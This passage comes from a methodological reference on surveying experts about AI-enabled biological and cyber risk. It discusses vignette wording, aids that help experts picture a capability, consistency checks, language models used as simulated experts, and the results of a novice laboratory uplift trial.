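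An individual expert's stated range is a less reliable warning. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. An expert whose ranges stay narrow regardless of that distance may not notice when a vignette goes beyond what they know, though a guess far from the average isn't necessarily wrong.

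### Helping experts to picture the capability

Organisers can show experts a demonstration or a transcript, let them use a model, or compare the AI with a human helper. No experiment seems to have had some experts estimate harm with one of these aids and others without it, so the evidence for all of them is indirect. The study of imagined illness suggests that making a capability easier to picture could correct an estimate that was too low. It could also raise an estimate that was already right, and organisers could not tell from the higher figure alone which had happened.

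**Demonstrations** may be the best way to convince an expert who doesn't believe something is possible, but they are bad at showing how often it happens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, solved about 99% of the easy puzzles on the Cybench benchmark, 50% of the medium ones and 14% of the hard ones, so an expert who watched it solve one hard puzzle would have seen an unusual result. Seven randomly chosen recordings of its attempts at hard puzzles would give a fairer impression, since about one would show a success. Few organisers will want to make a busy expert watch six failures, but a short summary of them would take only a minute.

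**Transcripts** record the model's steps, including wrong turns and any help from a person. They could settle part of the dispute between Group A and Group B, because a record of work on a realistic network would show whether the model can handle many connected problems or only self-contained puzzles. A long technical transcript will merely impress experts who don't understand it, so it should come from their own speciality and, in biology, from a harmless task. For a capability that does not exist yet, the organisers would have to invent the transcript, and reading a made-up success story can by itself lead experts to judge an outcome more probable.

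Hands-on use helps experts most when their idea of AI comes from an older model. But a short session probably understates what the model can do. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using AI often did worse than the same models alone, and there is no reason to think that a senior biologist would be much better at prompting on her first afternoon. Safeguards may also block her most relevant questions. She could then think that the vignette describes a large leap when the model she used is already close to that level. The organisers can reduce this risk by giving her the model's measured score as well as the score in the vignette, so that she knows how much more capable the described AI is.

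Using a model may affect an expert's choices as well as her beliefs. Sherman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. An expert who has just enjoyed using an AI system for her own research might be less willing to recommend restrictions on it. This is a reason to collect risk estimates separately from opinions about policy.

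**Comparison with a human helper** is the only one of these aids that draws directly on what domain experts already know. A virologist has seen how much students improve with good supervision, so "a patient specialist available at all hours" gives her something to reason from. It also suggests several things that may be false:

- A specialist in the room can watch a student's hands and correct them, which a text-based AI cannot do.
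- A human helper might become suspicious and call the police. An AI without safeguards would not.
- One specialist can help only a few people at a time, while a company can run many copies of a model at once.
- Specialists are usually competent across their whole field, but a model may do brilliantly on one task and fail at a simple one.

The word "specialist" can also make the AI sound more reliable than it is. On the virology test, o3 outscored the human experts but still got more than half of the questions wrong. A more accurate comparison would be "an adviser who answers by text at any hour and gets 44% of very hard troubleshooting questions right, where a specialist gets 22%". This is less memorable, but it lets the expert consider how a beginner would cope with an adviser who is often wrong.

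If an organiser can include only one aid, a corrected comparison of this kind seems the best choice. It takes one sentence, gives everyone on the panel the same information, and works for a capability that nobody can demonstrate yet. Where possible, half of the panel should answer without it, so that the organiser can see how it affected the estimates.

### When the condition has come true

Later survey answers give a reason for caution about using the conditional estimate as the new total risk once a capability exists, although that is the simplest step. Parry and colleagues ran their survey no earlier than August 2025, at least four months after o3 had matched the virologists. If their respondents had agreed with the earlier panel, they should have put the risk for 2028 near 1.5%. Their median was only 0.3%, even before they learned the results of the laboratory trial, and the survey's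 broader definition of harm should have made the figure higher.

The two surveys had different panels, and some of the later respondents may not have known about the o3 result. But the gap is too large to ignore, and the trial's results can't explain it. Perhaps the earlier experts expected a world in which AI reached that score to be much more alarming than it turned out to be. Or perhaps people get used to a capability once it has existed for a few months without disaster, though those few months would be poor evidence that it is safe. We can't tell from the medians which explanation is right. Asking the original experts again, and reminding them of their earlier answers, would be a better test.

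Some change between the two answers would be legitimate, because a real capability comes with details that the vignette left open. In the earlier example, the expert who did not know whether a model's weights would be open or closed estimated the risk at 0.875%. If the capability arrives in a closed model, her estimate should fall to 0.5% for the time being, without any change in her views.

When two conditions come true, adding their separate effects may give the wrong total. If the virology score and the long written questions each raise the risk from a baseline of 0.3% to 1.5%, adding both 1.2-point increases to the baseline gives 2.7%. That might be right if each capability removes a different obstacle for attackers, but if both are signs of the same general progress, the combined risk could be barely above 1.5%. Researchers who expect several conditions to come true close together should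 ask experts about the combination in advance.

Conditions that cover a range of results are easier to reuse. If a new laboratory trial found that 15% of novices with AI succeeded, we could interpolate linearly between the survey's answers for 5% and 25% to get a risk of 0.5%. We can't do this for the virology condition, because an AI either matches the top team or does not.

The worm condition shows how a vignette can go out of date without clearly coming true. It refers to a study at the end of 2025, so read literally it can no longer be met. Its main version also assumes open weights and no safeguards. For a model released with strong safeguards, as Mythos was, the matching survey estimate is the one for closed weights with safeguards. Someone who used the main version because the capability had arrived would be estimating the risk from an open release without safeguards, which had not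 happened.

The baseline is also out of date. Respondents compared the vignette with a world in which AI stopped improving after 2025, but AI has improved a great deal since. The estimated tripling of risk therefore no longer applies to any current decision. A developer deciding in late 2026 whether to release the weights of a model as capable as Mythos would need a baseline in which equally capable closed models already exist and defenders have had months to use them.

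## How vignettes are tested

Experts can misread a vignette. In SaferAI's first cybersecurity pilot, two people misunderstood the question so badly that the researchers discarded their answers. Survey researchers look for such problems with *cognitive interviews*. A participant reads the draft question, explains it in her own words, and thinks aloud while answering. The interviewer then asks about particular points, such as whom she pictured when she read "non-experts", whether she assumed that the company's safeguards worked, and whether she was counting accidents.

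Collecting only numbers in a trial run isn't enough to answer these questions. Suppose one biologist puts the risk at 1.7% and another at 7%. They may disagree about epidemics, or one may have taken "non-experts" to mean science graduates while the other included everyone. Righetti's model gives roughly these two figures for the two readings. An interview would show which explanation was right, and the vignette's author could then correct the wording.

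The interviewer should ask what the words mean, not how an attack would happen, because explaining an outcome tends to raise its judged probability. For the same reason, the people interviewed should not join the main panel, which makes the panel harder to fill when specialists are scarce. The early interviews could use biologists from outside biosecurity, although they may not be confused by the same phrases as specialists.

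### How the worm survey changed

Halstead and Righetti tested their questions in two rounds before the main survey. In each round, a few experts and superforecasters answered a draft, and the researchers revised it based on how people had interpreted it. The researchers left their own estimates out of the 16-page brief for the main survey to avoid anchoring respondents.

The main survey used a three-month period in its first wave and a twelve-month period in its second, in order to estimate annual risk. The first wave's answers could not have been reliably converted to annual ones. If a group of attackers has a 2% chance of being able to make a worm within three months, and each quarter is an independent attempt, its chance over a year is about 8% (1 − 0.98^4). But if the 2% mostly reflects doubt about whether the group has the skill at all, the annual chance is still close to 2%.

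The shorter period also fitted the vignette badly, because the imagined hackers need up to three months of full-time work to write the attack code. A hacker who began on the first day might have had no time left to use it. Halstead and Righetti don't give this as a reason for the change, but it could easily have come up in a cognitive interview.

Any change in the medians between the two waves could have come from the wording, changes in the panel or the news, so the waves do not show how much the new period altered people's answers. Half of the experts had dropped out by the second wave. Anthropic had also published a report on the misuse of its models for cyberattacks, and the researchers wanted respondents to be able to take it into account.

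Halstead and Righetti later decided that they should have shared the full report, though this would have made the answers less independent. A survey can get estimates free of the authors' influence as well as fully informed ones by asking respondents after the short brief and again after sharing the full report. The change between the two shows how far the report's figures and arguments moved people. This would not separate persuasion from anchoring, but respondents could say which argument had changed their minds.

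### Random assignment to different wordings

To find out whether wording affects the estimates, researchers can write several versions of a vignette and assign experts to them at random. The groups then differ only by chance, apart from the wording. A design with two versions of each of three features can test precision, vividness and length separately:

| Feature | First version | Second version |
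|---|---|---|
| Precision | "At least 20% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% without it." | "Many more novices succeeded with AI than without it." |
| Vividness | "They worked in a rented teaching laboratory with standard lighting and disposable gloves." | "They worked under humming strip lights, with the smell of disinfectant on their gloves." |
| Length | The condition alone | The condition and 100 words on how the organisers advertised the trial |

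Combining these gives eight vignettes. The plain and vivid sentences are about the same length, so that making a vignette vivid does not also make it longer. Neither sentence gives the novices a motive, and the extra 100 words contain nothing that should affect the risk of an epidemic.

If the vivid or longer versions produce higher estimates, the wording has probably distorted the estimates. A difference in estimates between the precise and vague versions is harder to interpret, because the vague one may lead people to imagine a different success rate. The researchers should look at the spread of the answers as well as their average. Precise wording has helped if experts who read it disagree less about what the condition means, even if their average estimate stays the same.

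It is hard to find enough specialists to test vignettes on. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the baseline estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. With answers this spread out, a researcher comparing two groups' raw estimates needs about 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a wording that doubles the estimate, but the biorisk survey had 46 experts.

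Far fewer experts are needed if each expert's estimate under the vignette is compared with their own baseline estimate. Everyone first answers the same plain baseline question, and the researcher then analyses how many times higher each person's estimate is under the vignette. Experts who disagree enormously about the baseline may still roughly agree on this multiple. If about two-thirds of them gave multiples within a factor of 2.2 of the typical one (an invented figure), about 42 people would be enough to detect a doubling. The same 42 can test all three features, because half of them see each version of each feature. Paying them about $700 each, the average in the worm survey, would cost about $30,000. Detecting whether two features interact, for example whether vividness matters more in a vague vignette, would take far more people.

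A survey with many vignettes can give each expert some in plain wording and others in vivid wording, chosen at random. The biorisk survey could have done this with its thirteen capability conditions. Researchers should also randomise the order of capability levels, since the ascending order in SaferAI's pilot may have pushed estimates up.

### Checking the answers for contradictions

A researcher can find some errors without knowing the truth, because some sets of answers cannot all be right. If each capability level includes everything an AI could do at the levels below it, an expert should not normally give a lower risk for a higher level. But she might take a very high level as a sign that defenders have much better tools too, so a lower estimate is a reason to ask her what she meant before discarding it.

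This check is easy to pass when all the levels are on the same page. Murray and colleagues suggest that seeing every task at once may have led the experts in their ransomware survey to give steadily rising estimates. Presenting the levels in random order, with other questions in between, would be a stricter test.

Another check uses the rule for total risk from the start of this reference:

P(H) = P(C) × P(H|C) + P(not C) × P(H|not C).

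The last product can't be negative, so P(H) must be at least P(C) × P(H|C). Dividing by P(H|C) gives

P(C) ≤ P(H) / P(H|C).

The median answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk survey were 0.3% unconditionally and 1.5% under the virology condition. For a person who gave both answers, P(C) can be at most 0.3 / 1.5, or 20%.

The 20% is a generous limit, since it assumes that there would be no risk at all without the capability. If the same person thought that a risk of 0.2% would remain, her P(C) would have to be

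(0.3 − 0.2) / (1.5 − 0.2) ≈ 8%.

The limit applies to each person but not to the medians of a group. Here are three invented experts whose answers are all consistent:

| | P(C) | Risk given C | Risk without C | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Ben | 60% | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Chloe | 10% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The medians for the risk given C and the total risk are the same as in the biorisk survey and seem to limit P(C) to 20%, but the median P(C) is 50%. No one has made a mistake. The medians are Ana's answers in the first two columns and Chloe's in the last two, so the bottom row doesn't describe any one person's beliefs. Averages can also break the rule. The average P(C) here is 40%, while the average total risk divided by the average risk given C is 38%.

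Published medians can't show that a panel was inconsistent. Researchers need to see each expert's answers, preferably while the expert is still taking the survey and can correct them.

The full equation can also reveal an expert who only half believes the vignette. The expert in the earlier example answers 0.9% instead of 1.5%. Her answers easily satisfy the upper limit on P(C), but they imply a total risk of 0.54%. If someone asks her directly for the total, she may well say 0.78%, the figure that follows from her real beliefs. The gap would give the researcher a reason to ask whether she had resisted the premise, though it would not prove that she had.

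Answers that pass every check can still be wrong. For example, a person who thinks AI is irrelevant to epidemics can answer 0.3% with and without each capability, and her answers will be consistent even if she is wrong.

### Language models as simulated experts

Language models can answer a vignette hundreds of times at little cost, so researchers have considered using them in place of scarce specialists. For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues compared nine human experts with five *simulated experts*. Each simulated expert was Claude Sonnet 4.5, given a description of an invented security specialist and told to play that person.

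For probabilities, such as the chance that attackers complete a step, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied through the risk model, and in some cases the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

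The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did. This could be real agreement, or it could be that one model given five descriptions doesn't produce five independent opinions. A second round also did little to improve the estimates, whereas people in a Delphi study usually learn from one another's reasons.

Sometimes the simulated experts gave a lower estimate for a harder task, even though they had been told that the AI could also do all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have been judging how relevant each task was to the attack. One human expert in the earlier pilot had apparently done the same. The researchers' difficulty ranking could also have been wrong.

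In two of the other eight risk models, where only simulated experts gave estimates, attacks appeared to do less damage with the AI of the time than with no AI. One reason was the argument that unreliable tools would hinder highly skilled attackers. The result also seems to have been partly an artefact of how the simulated experts changed the baseline ranges. Those ranges included a small chance of very large losses, but the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the average. A researcher who looked only at the final figure could have mistaken this for a finding about cybercrime.

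Nobody knows how much AI would add to ransomware losses, so none of these comparisons can show which group was closer to the truth. Estimates that matched the human experts' would also be wrong if the experts were wrong.

Simulated experts are most useful for testing wording if they are used before the survey. A researcher can ask a model for every plausible meaning of "non-experts", or ask it to list the details it had to assume to answer. If some of fifty runs assume open weights and others assume closed weights, the vignette probably needs a sentence specifying which. The researcher can also run all eight versions in the design above and check for strange answers.

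Language models are less reliable at predicting how much a change in wording will affect people. An article from QUT, an Australian university, discusses a study that used language models to forecast the results of social experiments. A model may correctly predict that one message will work better than another but misjudge the size of the difference. Combining the models' predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

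Testing whether picturing an outbreak makes virologists think it more likely requires an experiment with specialists. A model can't substitute for them, because its internal processes may have nothing to do with human imagination. If its training data described the imagination effect, it may also reproduce the result that psychologists would expect. A model trained on the published biorisk survey may likewise repeat the survey's 0.3% and 1.5% when given a similar question.

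### The laboratory trial

Forecasts about what people achieve with AI can be compared with real results. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial of novices used in earlier examples. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in detail.

The study's participants were 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 used the internet alone, and 77 used the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked independently for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing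 a harmless virus, which together resemble the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks. The table shows their median forecasts and the rates the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

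| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Five people succeeded with the internet alone and four with AI. The difference was not statistically significant. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three-quarters of the time.

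The superforecasters came closest in both columns, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small, but this order held in more than three-quarters of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew from the answers. The virologists did better on the proportional effect of AI, though only by a rough comparison of medians. By their medians, AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole group. The virologists seem to have misjudged beginners more than the effect of AI.

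### What the trial refutes

The result counts heavily against the 27% forecast. If novices with AI really had a 27% chance of success, the probability of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would be less than 1%. The forecast for the internet-only group fares much better. If the true rate were 12%, five or fewer successes among 76 would happen about 9% of the time. (These calculations treat each forecast as an exact rate, whereas the forecasters also gave ranges.)

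The trial is much less informative about how many times AI multiplies the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both the forecasters' 2.25 and the possibility that AI made success much less likely. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that so few people succeeded that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference.

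Other results favoured AI. The trial had five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and participants with AI had higher success rates on four of the five. On the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and those with AI succeeded about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 tracked steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

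Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* interprets this as some confidence that AI had no large effect, with signs of a modest one. A vignette author could therefore truthfully describe the same trial as "AI did not help novices complete the work" or "novices with AI got further at almost every step". A biologist might well give a higher estimate for the second, so the capability condition has to specify which outcome counts.

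The trial may also have underestimated what a determined person could do. In a commentary published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors notes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models and that 40% never uploaded an image to one. However, Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more were not detectably more successful at growing cells. The trial could also have overestimated real ability, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project.

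The results are for models from mid-2025, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. METR's commentary proposes repeating such trials about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, although the author thinks the shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Trials of expert teams would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. A vignette like Righetti's, in which AI helps specialists design a virus, will therefore be harder to check than one about novices.

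### Revisions after the result

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial result and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 forecasters who had best predicted the trial result, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

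Respondents also considered hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and still only 5% without it, the median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7% instead of 0.3%. Parry and colleagues summarise this as a fivefold uplift in skill accompanied by a doubling of the risk.

The answers suggest why the risk rises less than the skill. They fit a straight line fairly well:

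risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × (success rate in %).

At a 5% success rate, only 0.1 points of the 0.3% depend on novices. The other 0.2 points would presumably come from accidents, states and trained scientists. Multiplying the novices' part by five gives 0.5%, and adding the 0.2% gives 0.7%. This line summarises medians and may not match anyone's actual reasoning, but it shows that respondents could expect the risk only to double without doubting the danger from capable novices.

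Asking people before and after a result can also show whether they respond to a real result as they said they would to an imagined one. Active Site wanted the survey partly to record in advance how risk estimates would change. The published median was 0.3% when people assumed a 5% success rate in 2026, and 0.2% after they learned of a 5.2% rate in 2025. These figures are only loosely comparable because the first concerns newer models. A cleaner test would use the same condition both times and compare each person's two answers. A large difference would suggest that respondents hadn't fully pictured the result when asked to assume it.

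### From laboratory success to an epidemic

The trial tested how AI access affects laboratory success, but not how laboratory success could lead to an epidemic, which is what experts judge in a biosecurity vignette. A forecaster who predicted the trial's success rates perfectly could still be badly wrong about how many people would want to attack, whether they could get materials, or whether health officials would contain an outbreak.

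Nobody can run that experiment, and real events provide evidence so slowly that the link may never be properly tested. In the earlier example, ten years without an epidemic would barely favour an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5%. It would take about 190 years without an epidemic to favour the lower estimate tenfold, and AI and medicine would both change in that time. A single epidemic would favour the higher estimate fivefold, but only if investigators could agree that people had caused it.

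Researchers can still test some of the steps in between. Judges can score harmless planning exercises, as in the RAND study of attack plans. Novices in a trial could complete the tasks as one continuous project and obtain their own harmless materials, which would show how much testing the tasks separately overstates their ability. Police records might show whether more people are attempting attacks, although they would miss attempts that fail unnoticed.

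Vignettes about common cybercrimes are easier to check than vignettes about rare ones. Ransomware attacks happen every year, so if an AI reaches a capability level that SaferAI's experts considered, researchers can compare the experts' estimates of the number of attacks and the losses with later incident data. They would have to allow for unreported attacks, changes in defence and the possibility that criminals had no access to the model. Worms that cause $10 billion in damage are much rarer, and decades could pass without enough cases to judge estimates of their probability.
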